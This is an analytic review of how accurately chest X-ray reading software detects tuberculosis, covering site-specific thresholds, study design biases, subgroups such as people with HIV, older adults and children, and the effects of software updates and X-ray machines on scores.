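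| 21 | Lesotho and South Africa | 5,304 people from the Lesotho survey and 1,220 clinic patients with symptoms | Nzimande and colleagues | about 78% |
| 50 | Dhaka, three screening centres | 23,954 people, 98.4% with symptoms | Qin, Ahmed and colleagues | 62% |

On this reading, the difference between thresholds of 3 and 9 is modest. In a sample of 258 cases, the threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the scores of about 26 people, those who scored lowest. The confidence interval for sensitivity at a threshold of 3 ran from 86% to 93%. Chance alone could account for much of the difference between the first three rows.

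The five results aren't independent either. One of the five South African studies behind the threshold of 5 is the national survey that produced the threshold of 3. The threshold of 9 came from a Lesotho survey that also supplied most of the people in the analysis that gave 21. That leaves roughly three bodies of evidence, from South African communities, Lesotho and Dhaka, and only Dhaka's result is far from the rest.

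### How much of the gap is study design?

A threshold for 90% sensitivity depends only on the scores of people with tuberculosis, so adding or removing healthy people doesn't change it. Two features of these studies that look suspicious therefore can't have affected the thresholds. Qin and colleagues picked two healthy people for every sick one, and they had no laboratory results for people with neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray.

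The specificity of 56% measured in the South African survey, at a threshold of 3, leaves out the roughly 74% of people who had no symptoms and a clear X-ray, because staff tested none of them. If CAD4TB would have cleared all of them, its specificity in the whole community would be about 89%, so the true figure lies somewhere between 56% and 89%. Qin and colleagues write that their estimates of both sensitivity and specificity are probably too high, but their specificity estimate is almost certainly too low. Codlin and colleagues say that their own sample also underestimates specificity. The false-alarm figures in the 9,000-person model are too high for the same reason, so finding each extra case probably takes fewer than 65 tests.

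A threshold can shift depending on which sick people enter the sample, and the studies differ on this in at least three ways.

In Ho Chi Minh City, a radiologist looked at each X-ray first, and staff normally asked for sputum only if it seemed abnormal. Nearly all the people with confirmed tuberculosis therefore had X-rays that a radiologist had already judged abnormal, which raises the software's measured sensitivity. The South African data can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Doctors there had read 18 of the 258 cases as normal. If CAD4TB missed all 18 at the threshold of 46, leaving them out would raise its sensitivity from 66% to 71%, so a filter like this one explains at most 5 points of a fall of about 29. The estimate is rough, because doctors in the two countries may have drawn the line between normal and abnormal differently.

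The laboratory test matters more. Both Asian studies relied on Xpert, whereas the South African survey also used culture, which can find tuberculosis in people who have very few bacteria in their sputum and often have fainter X-ray changes. In South Africa, 61 of the 258 cases had no clear positive on Xpert and would not have counted as sick in Dhaka. If CAD4TB missed all 61 at a threshold of 50, its sensitivity among the remaining 197 would be 84%. Culture can therefore explain at most 20 of the 26 points of sensitivity lost in the move from Dhaka, and something else must explain the rest.

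The real effects are surely smaller than these upper limits. A more realistic guess might be that the software missed two-thirds of the people whom only culture identified. Culture would then account for about 10 of the 26 points lost with the threshold from Dhaka. For the threshold from Ho Chi Minh City, applying the same guess to both groups, the 61 and the 18, would account for about half of the fall. Assuming that the software missed everyone in both groups would explain the whole fall, but it would require 79 of the 88 people whom CAD4TB missed to belong to them. The two-thirds is only an illustration, and anyone with the individual scores could quickly replace it with the real figure.

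The South African data omit part of the failure because people who had tuberculosis but no symptoms and a clear X-ray never had a laboratory test. They would presumably have scored low. Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, screened 9,914 people in rural South Africa and took sputum from anyone with symptoms or a score above a deliberately low threshold. A radiologist had read 19% of their 99 confirmed cases as normal, compared with 7% in the national survey. If the national survey's share had also been 19%, and all the added cases had scored below 50, CAD4TB's sensitivity at the Dhaka threshold would drop from 64% to about 56%.

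### What is left for the populations

After these corrections, about 15 points of the fall from Dhaka remain, on a generous reading of the design effects. The obvious explanation is that people who seek care tend to have more advanced disease, a difference WHO describes between triage and screening. In South Africa, 57% of the people with tuberculosis reported no symptoms, while almost everyone in the Dhaka study had some. I would call this a spectrum shift and a real difference between populations, though someone who regards recruitment as part of study design could reasonably call it a difference in design.

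The two Lesotho figures also support this. When Nzimande and colleagues combined the survey with clinic patients who had symptoms, those patients supplied 134 of the 288 cases, and the threshold was 21 instead of 9. Most of the cases still came from Lesotho. But the two analyses also treated untested people differently, so the clinic patients may not explain the whole increase.

Qin and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between people with and without symptoms at a threshold of 0.5. Their sample could hardly have shown one, because people without symptoms got a sputum test only if a doctor considered their X-ray abnormal. All 18 cases with normal-looking X-rays were among the 110 people with symptoms. This selection raised the scores of the group without symptoms, which one would otherwise expect to score lower.

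HIV or differences in the X-ray machines may explain why the Vietnamese thresholds were too high for South Africa. None of the Vietnamese people with tuberculosis had HIV, while at least a quarter of the South Africans with tuberculosis did. Age doesn't explain the gap. In South Africa the software caught fewer of the older cases at a fixed threshold, so an older population should need a lower threshold. Ho Chi Minh City needed a higher one, even though 62% of its people with tuberculosis were 55 or older, against 28% in South Africa. Earlier tuberculosis doesn't explain the gap either, because it was about equally common among the cases in both places, at 39% and 35%.

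Comparing sites within one study gives better evidence that places differ, because the researchers and methods stay the same. *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection* (Qin, Sander and colleagues, 2019) compared sites in Nepal and Cameroon using three products. A single threshold for all sites performed differently at each. Even this design can't show whether the differences came from the patients or the X-ray machines.

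Separating the effects of population and study design matters less to a programme manager than to a researcher, because a published threshold reflects both.

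## Which patients does the software read worst, and how much is due to HIV?

The software performs worst on young children, and WHO does not recommend it for anyone under 15. Among adults, studies have repeatedly found lower accuracy in older people and in people who have had tuberculosis before. Most studies also find lower accuracy in people with HIV, but how much lower depends on the product and probably on whether the HIV is treated. This difference is too small to explain why some places need such different thresholds.

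### How HIV, age and old scars change an X-ray

Much of the lung damage visible on a tuberculosis patient's X-ray comes from the immune system's attack on the bacterium. In many adults this attack leaves cavities, which are easy to see. HIV destroys the immune cells that direct the attack, so people with advanced HIV who develop tuberculosis tend to have fewer cavities and vaguer shadows, and their X-rays sometimes look almost normal.

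HIV also makes people more vulnerable to other lung infections, which can look like tuberculosis on an X-ray. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of the subgroup evidence by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites an Ethiopian study of patients with HIV and pneumonia-like illness. The X-ray features of tuberculosis, bacterial pneumonia and Pneumocystis pneumonia (a fungal infection) overlapped, and no single feature distinguished them. In terms of the two curves from earlier, untreated HIV could lower the scores of people with tuberculosis and raise the scores of people without it. Antiretroviral drugs suppress the virus and let the immune system recover, so both effects should shrink with treatment.

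Past tuberculosis mostly raises the scores of people who don't have active disease. Cured patients can have scars and shrunken areas of lung for life, and these look like active disease on an X-ray. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* compared X-ray scores with PET–CT scans, which show the structure of the lungs and where tissue is unusually active. Three products gave higher scores to people whose scans suggested inactive tuberculosis than to people with normal lungs or other kinds of lesion.

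Older people have had more years to develop such scars and other chronic lung conditions. Some jobs speed up this damage. Many former gold miners in South Africa have silicosis, a scarring disease caused by inhaled dust, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which software with a high AUC still had inadequate specificity among them.

### Five South African community studies

Scott and colleagues measured several of these effects in the same data. They pooled five projects that looked for tuberculosis in South African communities between 2016 and 2023. The projects screened 52,474 people and diagnosed 530 of them. The analysis includes 501 of those cases and 938 controls chosen at random from people whose Xpert Ultra and culture results were both negative. CAD4TB version 7 scored every X-ray.

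The software's overall AUC was 0.83. At a threshold of 5, it caught 90% of cases but had a specificity of only 44.9%. At the developer's threshold of 50, it caught 62.1% of cases.

At 1% prevalence, a programme using a threshold of 5 would send 5,545 of every 10,000 people for an Xpert test, compared with 1,082 at a threshold of 50. Scott and colleagues estimate that, allowing for cases Xpert misses, the programme would find 59 of the 100 people with tuberculosis at a threshold of 5 and 40 at 50. The cost per case found and treated is lowest at a threshold of 50 ($2,207, compared with $3,745 at 5), but this average is a poor guide for choosing between them. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 would find 19 more people for about $131,000 more, or roughly $6,900 each. Skipping the X-ray and giving everyone an Xpert test would find another six, at about $14,000 each.

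Accuracy differed between groups of patients:

| Group | AUC in this group | AUC in the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with HIV | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.0037 |
| Over 55 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.0024 |
| Earlier tuberculosis | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.023 |
| No symptoms | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.0079 |
| Women | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.071 |
| Diabetes | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The paper gives two p-values for symptoms, 0.0079 in the abstract and text and 0.079 in a figure. The confidence intervals around the two AUCs imply a value of about 0.01, so the figure is almost certainly missing a zero and the difference is statistically significant. The diabetes result is inconclusive because only 66 people in the data were known to have diabetes.

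A fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.76 is large in practice. If the scores followed bell-shaped curves like those in the earlier example, it would lower specificity at 90% sensitivity from about 57% to 39%.

How the five projects chose people for testing complicates the HIV result. Two asked for sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The other three also tested people at high risk, including everyone with HIV, whatever their X-ray showed. A person with HIV, tuberculosis and a near-normal X-ray was therefore more likely to enter the data than a similar person without HIV, which would exaggerate the loss of sensitivity. But the same rule left out many healthy people without HIV whose X-rays were clear, which lowers the AUC in the comparison group and hides part of any HIV effect. It is hard to say which bias is larger. The AUC did not differ significantly between the five projects,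 which is mildly reassuring.

Some of the people the software misses may be less likely to infect others. In three of the projects, 131 people with tuberculosis had a full set of tests for infectiousness, and 44 were probably infectious. At a threshold of 5 the software flagged all 44, and at 17 it flagged 41. These results may slightly overstate how well it finds infectious people, because a cavity on the X-ray was one of the ways to qualify as infectious, and cavities are the sign the software detects best.

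Scott and colleagues point out that older people and people with HIV are more likely to die of tuberculosis, so a missed case is most dangerous in two of the groups for which the software is least accurate.

### Earlier tuberculosis and age

The evidence about earlier tuberculosis is the most consistent. Most of the 12 products that Codlin and colleagues tested in Vietnam did significantly worse in people who had had the disease before. Chen and colleagues cite a study of two products, each set to catch about 90% of cases. Among people without active tuberculosis, the products wrongly flagged about 40% of those who had never had the disease and 76–78% of those who had (specificity of about 60% and 22–24%).

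Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest X-ray algorithms*, tested seven products on 3,901 outpatients with a cough in seven countries. Thresholds tailored to each country or patient group generally improved the results, but not for people with previous tuberculosis, people aged 50 and over, or people with HIV. The earlier example of a healthy population with more scars predicts this result.

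Raising the threshold for people with scars is also risky because they are more likely to have active tuberculosis, which is a reason to lower it. In Scott and colleagues' data, 39% of the people with tuberculosis had had it before, compared with 24% of the controls, so people with previous tuberculosis had about twice the odds of active disease. Chen and colleagues suggest a separate procedure for these patients, using older X-rays and their medical history. An older X-ray can show that a scar was already there three years ago, which changing the threshold cannot do.

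The effect of age is harder to interpret. Some of it must come from scars left by earlier tuberculosis, since older people have had longer to catch the disease and not all of them know they had it. But scars can't be the whole explanation, because Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity as well as lower specificity in people over 55, and extra scars should, if anything, raise the scores of sick people.

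The evidence about sex is less consistent. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which CAD4TB caught 98% of men with tuberculosis and 88% of women, and several other datasets also show worse results for women. In the South African data, the difference in AUC between men and women could be due to chance. Women may have less advanced disease when they are tested, or their images may differ in other ways, but these studies don't distinguish between the two explanations.

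### Children

An estimated 1.2 million children under 15 fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024, according to Doctors Without Borders' *WHO algorithms could double number of children treated for TB*. Laboratory tests work poorly for them, because young children struggle to cough up sputum and what they produce contains few bacteria. Doctors therefore rely more on X-rays, so good software for reading them would be especially useful.

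Tuberculosis in adults is mainly in the lung tissue, but in young children the typical sign is swollen lymph nodes in the chest, which may show up on an X-ray only as a narrowed or displaced airway. Palmer, Seddon and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*, tested CAD4TB version 7 on 80 X-rays of South African children under 13. Specialists had judged half of the images to show tuberculosis. The AUC was 0.58, barely better than guessing, and the median scores of the two halves were 51.5 and 50.6, so no threshold could separate them.

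The researchers then retrained the model on 445 other children's X-rays, which raised the AUC to 0.72 and moved the median scores apart, to 57.9 and 31.8. The test was hard for an adult product because half of the children were younger than 18 months, and the developer licenses the software only for children over four. The specialists' opinions were also an imperfect standard, because the specialists agreed with each other only moderately.

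Other results are similar. *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis* (Carvalho, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.71 among 179 patients aged 14 or under in Rio de Janeiro, with a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 86%. The sensitivity and specificity are probably optimistic, because the team chose the threshold on the same patients it used to measure accuracy. Only 25 of the children had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and two of the paper's authors work for the software's developer. The paper also cites a Gambian study in which CAD4TB detected 19% of children with tuberculosis, with a specificity of 99%.

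The problem seems to ease with age. Palmer, Derks and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children*, compared the scores for severe and mild disease in 526 children already diagnosed with tuberculosis. On CAD4TB, the median scores differed by 5 points in children under two, 7 points between two and five, and 19 points in older children. Several of the severe cases with low scores had compressed airways, which rarely appear in adult training images.

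Retraining the software may not be enough, because people struggle with these images too. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, expert readers identified 46% of confirmed cases in Spain and 31% in Mozambique, though the Mozambican figure is based on only ten children. Part of the difficulty is probably that chest X-rays don't always show the disease clearly.

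### The disputed effect of HIV

The strongest evidence that HIV lowers sensitivity comes from *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test* (2022), which combined individual patient records from four studies of people who sought care for symptoms. Of the 3,727 patients, 621 had HIV and 645 had confirmed tuberculosis. The researchers ran three products on the same X-rays, using one fixed threshold for each product, and adjusted for other patient characteristics.

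They also compared smear-negative with smear-positive tuberculosis. A smear is a sputum sample examined under a microscope, and a negative smear means the patient is coughing up too few bacteria to see. The table gives the differences in sensitivity in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Product | With HIV, compared with no HIV | Smear-negative, compared with smear-positive |
|---|---|---|
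| CAD4TB version 6 | −13.4 (−21.1 to −6.9) | −12.3 (−19.5 to −6.1) |
| qXR version 2 | −13.4 (−21.5 to −6.6) | −16.6 (−24.4 to −9.9) |
| Lunit version 3.1 | +2.2 (−3.6 to +6.3) | −17.2 (−24.6 to −10.5) |

All three products missed a larger share of the people with few bacteria, but only two missed a larger share of the people with HIV. Lunit's confidence interval rules out a loss of sensitivity anywhere near 13 points. All three products read the same images from the same patients, so HIV can't have made the disease invisible. Lunit's result doesn't prove that it ranks the images of people with HIV well. A product that gave everyone with HIV a somewhat higher score, with or without tuberculosis, would keep its sensitivity but raise more false alarms.

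Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, recruited 1,978 adults with symptoms in Zambia and tested software at a threshold fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues report that the software's sensitivity in this study was 82% and its specificity 65% in people with HIV, compared with 90% and 72% in people without HIV.

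When sensitivity and specificity both fall, a new threshold can't restore both. If the scores follow bell curves, the Zambian figures correspond to an AUC of 0.91 in people without HIV and 0.82 in people with it, about the same gap as in South Africa. Restoring 90% sensitivity in people with HIV would then lower specificity to about 51%. The result was similar in an early analysis of the seven-country cohort, which covered five of the products. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB's specificity was 46% in people with HIV and 74% overall.

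The main evidence against an effect of HIV comes from the mobile screening programme in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, described earlier, whose radiologist read 19 of 99 confirmed cases as normal. About 30% of the 9,914 people it screened had HIV. Neither version 5 nor version 6 of CAD4TB performed significantly differently in people with and without HIV. Among people with tuberculosis, scores didn't differ significantly by HIV status either. The researchers suggest that widespread antiretroviral treatment had restored patients' immune systems.

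That explanation is plausible, but the sample was also small. With all 99 cases, the 95% confidence interval for version 5's AUC ran from 0.73 to 0.83. If, say, 40 of the 99 had HIV, the two groups' AUCs would have to differ by about 0.10 to reach statistical significance, and a study this size would miss a true gap of 0.09, which Scott and colleagues found, more often than not.

The national survey that Qin and colleagues used has the same weakness, and the HIV difference there was also not significant. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* reports almost equal sensitivity in people with HIV (89.5%) and without it (90.2%). Those figures are for CAD4TB combined with a blood test, so they can't show how sensitive the software is alone.

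Product version doesn't explain the disagreement, because version 6 of CAD4TB lost 13 points of sensitivity in the combined clinic data but showed no significant loss in KwaZulu-Natal. The South African results also aren't fully independent. Researchers from the rural programme supplied scores to Scott and colleagues, so both analyses probably include some of the same people.

Confounding could explain part of the gap. People with HIV are more likely to have had tuberculosis before, and Scott and colleagues split their AUCs by one characteristic at a time, so the AUC of 0.76 in people with HIV may partly reflect scars from earlier tuberculosis. The combined clinic data are better on this point because the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Two of the three products still performed clearly worse in people with HIV.

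HIV probably does lower accuracy for many products, and most of the studies that found no effect were too small to rule one out. How much treatment reduces the effect is much less certain. Chen and colleagues report that qXR flagged only 58 of 116 people diagnosed with tuberculosis at a clinic for people with advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique. That low share could reflect advanced HIV, but a laboratory had confirmed only 24 of the diagnoses, so some of the people the software didn't flag may not have had tuberculosis. A convincing test would compare treated and untreated patients, with sputum results for all of them.

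### A patient's HIV status and a region's HIV prevalence

Even if the software misses more people with HIV, a region with a lot of HIV needs a lower threshold only if the effect on each patient is large enough, and common enough, to move the region's average.

A rough calculation suggests that HIV explains less than half of the fall in CAD4TB's sensitivity between Ho Chi Minh City and South Africa, which was about 29 points. In the South African national survey, between 25% and 42% of the people with tuberculosis had HIV, depending on how many of those with unknown status had it. If HIV lowers sensitivity by 13.4 points, as it did for CAD4TB in the combined clinic data, overall sensitivity would be 3 to 6 points lower than in a place with no HIV. Even if HIV lowered sensitivity by twice as much, it would explain at most 11 of the 29 points.

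South Africa allows a more direct comparison. In the national survey and the five community studies, CAD4TB version 7 needed thresholds of 3 and 5 to reach 90% sensitivity. In the seven-country cohort, the same version flagged 93% of South African clinic patients with tuberculosis at a threshold of 36. HIV is common in both settings, and both groups of researchers used Xpert Ultra and culture. The obvious difference is that everyone in the clinic group had been coughing for at least two weeks, while more than half of the community cases had no symptoms.

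The programme in KwaZulu-Natal had a similar experience. It began with a threshold of 60 for CAD4TB version 5, because studies of clinic patients suggested that this would catch more than 80% of cases. In the pilot, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that the radiologist considered abnormal, so the team lowered the threshold to 25. About a third of the people later confirmed to have tuberculosis scored below 60. HIV is very common in the region, but patients' HIV status made no detectable difference to their scores. Nearly 80% of the confirmed cases had no symptoms, which is a more likely reason that the threshold from clinic studies worked so poorly.

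Large differences also appear between countries where HIV is rare. In the multinational cohort, CAD4TB combined with a blood test caught 62% of people with tuberculosis in the Philippines and 100% in India, at the same cut-offs. The Philippine group included only 29 cases, but the confidence intervals for the two countries don't overlap.

A region's HIV prevalence could still matter indirectly. An HIV epidemic increases tuberculosis, which leaves more people with lung scars years later, and it brings other lung infections that raise the scores of people without tuberculosis. These changes would mainly lower the software's specificity, and a programme can measure them directly by recording who has had tuberculosis before. HIV prevalence is at best a rough proxy for them, and a worse one as more people receive HIV treatment.

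How advanced the disease is among the people screened and what share of them have old scars both matter more than HIV prevalence when a site sets its threshold. The evidence therefore doesn't support naming HIV prevalence as a main reason for site-specific thresholds, but it does support checking accuracy separately in people with HIV at any site that screens many of them.

The paper on the combined clinic data goes further and recommends thresholds "stratified by HIV and smear status". A clinic can know a patient's HIV status before the X-ray, but it learns the smear result only by testing sputum, and the X-ray is used to decide who gives sputum.

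Chen and colleagues argue that the X-ray score shouldn't decide whether people with HIV who are already ill get tested for tuberculosis. WHO recommends that adults and adolescents with HIV who have symptoms of tuberculosis, are seriously ill or have advanced HIV receive a molecular test and a urine test for the disease together from the start.

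## Do X-ray machines and software updates change the score?

Software updates change the score. After one update, a programme that kept its old threshold would miss more than twice as many people with tuberculosis as before. X-ray machines can change the score too, but the size of the effect is mostly unknown, because in nearly every study different machines imaged different kinds of patient.

### One update, measured on 6,524 X-rays

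One of the five CAD4TB thresholds compared earlier came from Nzimande and colleagues' data from Lesotho and South Africa. They also ran versions 6 and 7 of the software, which Delft Imaging released in 2018 and 2021, on the same images from 6,524 people. Xpert Ultra or culture confirmed tuberculosis in 288 of them.

Version 7 was more accurate than version 6, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83. But the threshold that caught 90% of the people with tuberculosis fell from 52 in version 6 to 21 in version 7.

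If a programme installed version 7 and left the threshold at 52, at least a quarter of people with tuberculosis would go home without a laboratory test, because a quarter of them scored below about 42 on that version. The table applies this scenario to the people in the study.

| | Version 6, threshold 52 | Version 7, threshold 52 | Version 7, threshold 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis missed (of 288) | 29 | at least 72 | 29 |
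| People without tuberculosis flagged (of 6,236) | about 2,810 | fewer than 1,560 | about 2,180 |

With the new threshold, the updated software lets the programme find the same number of cases with about 20% fewer laboratory tests. If the programme keeps the old threshold, the number of tests falls by more than 40% and the share that come back positive almost certainly rises. As in the earlier example of a new machine, the laboratory's figures would then not show that the programme was missing cases.

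Choosing a new threshold after an update restores average sensitivity, but it can still change which patients are missed. On version 6, people with and without HIV needed almost the same threshold for 90% sensitivity (52 and 50). On version 7, they needed 29 and 9, so a single threshold of 21 catches more than 90% of tuberculosis cases in people with HIV and less than 90% in people without it. The thresholds for men and women also moved further apart, from 57 and 49 to 29 and 7. These group thresholds are based on small numbers, but they are a reason to recheck sensitivity by group after an update.

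Nzimande and colleagues say their result agrees with earlier work by Fehr and others. In a 2022 preprint, Fehr and Wong compared three CAD4TB versions and reported similar accuracy but markedly different thresholds.

### Why there is no conversion table

A score of 52 on version 6 does not always correspond to 21 on version 7. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested the same update on 12,890 X-rays from the Dhaka screening centres, where the threshold for 90% sensitivity fell only from 62 to 50. They also tested an update of qXR, whose threshold hardly changed.

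*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) found a change in the opposite direction, with version 3.9 of Lunit's software giving higher scores than version 3.1 to both sick and healthy people. The study ran both versions on images of 2,708 people from mobile screening in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive Xpert Ultra result.

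In each row of this table, the old version missed about 10% of cases at the old threshold.

| Update | Place | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Cases missed if the old threshold stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 6 to 7 | South Africa and Lesotho | 52, then 21 | at least 25% |
| CAD4TB 6 to 7 | Dhaka | 62, then 50 | about 13% (interpolated) |
| qXR 2 to 3 | Dhaka | 61, then 60 | about 10% (interpolated) |
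| Lunit 3.1 to 3.9 | Ho Chi Minh City | 0.217, then 0.480 | 4% |

The same CAD4TB update did much less harm in Dhaka because version 7 gave most people with tuberculosis there very high scores. Their median score was 97, and sensitivity stayed above 80% until the threshold reached about 81. In southern Africa, many more of those with the disease had middling scores, so too high a threshold excluded more of them.

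An update changes different people's scores by different amounts, unlike the earlier example, where every score moved by the same amount. In Dhaka, CAD4TB's median score rose from 81 to 97 among people with tuberculosis and fell from 53 to 10 among people without it. The new version is a different model, and how far the threshold has to move depends on who is being screened.

Lunit missed fewer cases at the old threshold, but its specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, and it flagged 570 more people for testing to find 17 more cases. That is about 34 tests per extra case. A programme that considers one missed case as bad as 49 wasted tests would accept this, but a laboratory already working at capacity could not run the extra tests.

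Raising the Lunit threshold to 0.480 brought the number of flagged people back to within 4% of the old figure, but it also removed the benefit of the update. The new version's AUC was significantly higher (0.78 against 0.76), yet at 90% sensitivity its specificity was no better than the old version's. Most of the gain in AUC came at sensitivities between 25% and 75%, where few screening programmes would set a threshold. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise a new version as more accurate even if it makes no difference to a programme aiming for 90% sensitivity.

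Programmes often get no warning of these changes. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give little guidance on what has changed between versions. Some updates only alter the user interface or processing speed and shouldn't affect scores, but a programme can't tell which kind it has received. According to *Scanned*, a review of global investment in the software and portable X-ray machines, many users don't know that the threshold can be changed.

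The evidence that software updates change the score is strong, mainly because it is easy to collect. Researchers can run the old and new versions on the same stored images. The patients, machines and laboratory results are then identical, so only the software can explain a difference. A screening programme that keeps its old images can make the same comparison.

### Five machines in Lesotho and South Africa

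The effect of equipment is harder to study, because nobody can retake an old image on a new machine. Nzimande and colleagues compared five X-ray systems. To their knowledge, theirs is the only study to report a separate threshold for each system. The thresholds below are for 90% sensitivity.

| X-ray system | People imaged | Cases | Version 6 threshold | Version 7 threshold | Version 7 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
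| Fujifilm | Clinic patients, South Africa | 65 | 51 | 29 | 0.91 |
| Delft Light (portable) | Clinic patients, Lesotho | 69 | 53 | 28 | 0.84 |
| Innomed, first detector | Survey participants, Lesotho | 48 | 54 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Innomed, second detector | Survey participants, Lesotho | 89 | 52 | 26 | 0.87 |
| Sedecal | Survey participants, Lesotho | 17 | 53 | 39 | 0.83 |

The range from 7 to 39 is less alarming than it looks because both extremes come from the machines with the fewest cases. The three machines with the most cases needed 26, 28 and 29.

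With 17 cases, the Sedecal threshold depends on the scores of about two people. If a threshold truly caught 90% of cases, there would be a one-in-six chance that none of the 17 patients scored below it, and the study would then set the threshold too high. The Innomed figure of 7 depends on the scores of about five people.

The AUCs are no more conclusive. Fujifilm did significantly better than the first Innomed system (p = 0.04), but five machines give ten pairs to compare. Even if all the machines were the same, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The difference was no longer significant after Nzimande and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

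The effect of the machine also can't be separated from differences between the patients. All the South African images came from the Fujifilm system, which nobody used in Lesotho, so the 542 people in the South African group are the same people as in the Fujifilm group. The paper's totals imply that the clinics and the survey also used different machines. The Fujifilm and Delft groups add up to exactly the 1,220 clinic patients, all of whom had symptoms, and the other three groups add up to exactly the 5,304 survey participants. Comparing a Fujifilm image with an Innomed image therefore also means comparing a South African clinic patient with a person surveyed in Lesotho.

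The fairest comparison in the table is between the two clinic machines, which imaged people recruited in the same way in two countries. Their thresholds were 28 and 29. This is some reassurance that the machines are interchangeable, though differences between the patients could have cancelled out a difference between the machines.

Version 6 is more reassuring still, because its thresholds for the same images ranged only from 51 to 54. The range is narrow partly because each point on version 6's scale represents a larger change in specificity. Near these thresholds, one point changes specificity by about 2.5 percentage points on version 6 and about 1 on version 7, so a 3-point spread on version 6 is equivalent to perhaps 8 points on version 7, where the actual spread was 32. Either version 7 is more sensitive to the equipment, or a few unusual patients produced the extreme values. These data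 can't distinguish the two explanations, though the second is easy to believe with so few cases.

The study of 12 products in Ho Chi Minh City offers slightly better evidence that some products are sensitive to the machine. Its images came from two X-ray systems, made by JPI Healthcare and DRTECH. Codlin and colleagues compared the AUC on each system for the seven best products, whose developers all said that the type of machine didn't matter. OXIPIT's product scored 0.77 on JPI images and 0.65 on DRTECH images (p = 0.006), and DeepTek's scored 0.81 and 0.72 (p = 0.027). Only OXIPIT's difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons.

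The patients differed here too, since 19% of the people imaged on DRTECH had tuberculosis, compared with 6% of those imaged on JPI. But if the DRTECH patients' X-rays had been harder to read, all the products would probably have done worse on them, and the AUCs of Lunit and JF Healthcare differed by only 0.01 between the two machines. It is plausible that the problem was specific to certain products.

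### The same person on two machines

Imaging each person on both machines keeps differences between patients from affecting the comparison. *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding* (Vo, Codlin and colleagues, 2021) did this with a 3.5-kilogram battery-powered Fujifilm machine. Patients at the National Lung Hospital in Hanoi, Vietnam, had an X-ray on the hospital's fixed machine and another on the portable one immediately afterwards. Three radiologists rated the portable images as worse (3.71 out of 5, against 3.99), but qXR version 3's mean score was 0.48 for both sets.

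The team repeated the comparison at community screening events, using a mains-powered machine as the reference. The mean scores were 0.21 for the portable machine and 0.20 for the mains-powered one. This second test was easier to pass because only the X-ray source differed. Both machines used the same Fujifilm detector, the flat panel that records and processes the image.

These results make a large, uniform score shift unlikely for this product and these machines, but they are much weaker evidence about individual patients. If the portable machine raised half of the scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1, the means would match, but some people near the threshold would get a different decision. A programme needs to know how many people cross the threshold in each direction, and comparing means doesn't measure that.

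Two other recent studies of portable machines don't show whether the type of machine changes the software's score. In *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation for tuberculosis*, Salindri, Bampi and colleagues (2025) used the same Fujifilm model with Lunit's software on 3,399 men in a Brazilian prison. The software ranked the portable images well, with an AUC of 0.89, but the study had no fixed machine for comparison. AuntMinnie's *Portable chest x-ray images validated in TB patients* describes a test of a different handheld machine against a standard one. Radiologists' readings of the two sets of images agreed 87% of the time on average, which doesn't show whether software would score the two sets alike.

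The best proof that the imaging process alone can change a score comes from photographing X-ray film, a more drastic change than switching machines. Many clinics still keep X-rays on film, and DeepTek's Genki software accepts photographs of film as well as digital files. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the analog divide*, printed the digital X-rays of 1,466 adults on film and photographed the prints with a mobile phone, which gave them two versions of each person's X-ray.

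The photographs scored about the same as the digital files among the 58 people with tuberculosis, but higher among the rest. The AUCs didn't differ significantly (0.94 for the digital files and 0.92 for the photographs), but at a sensitivity of 91%, the specificity was 89.3% with digital files and 81.1% with photographs. In a population of 10,000 with 1% prevalence, using photographs would produce about 810 more false alarms.

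Since only the healthy people's scores moved, a new threshold can't restore the original accuracy. Specificity was 81.1% even with a slightly higher threshold for the photographs (0.23 instead of 0.20). The photographs were also unusually good, taken in a dark room with a light box and a tripod. Images from two digital machines presumably differ less than a photograph of a film differs from the original file, so this experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it is for ordinary equipment.

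### How software can learn to recognise the machine

An X-ray machine can also affect the score without making the image worse. During training, a neural network learns to predict a label, here tuberculosis or no tuberculosis, from any patterns in the pixels that help, whether or not they come from the lungs. Each machine leaves its own traces in the image, such as grain, contrast or letters printed in a corner. If one machine imaged more people with tuberculosis than another, the network can learn to use these traces to predict the disease.

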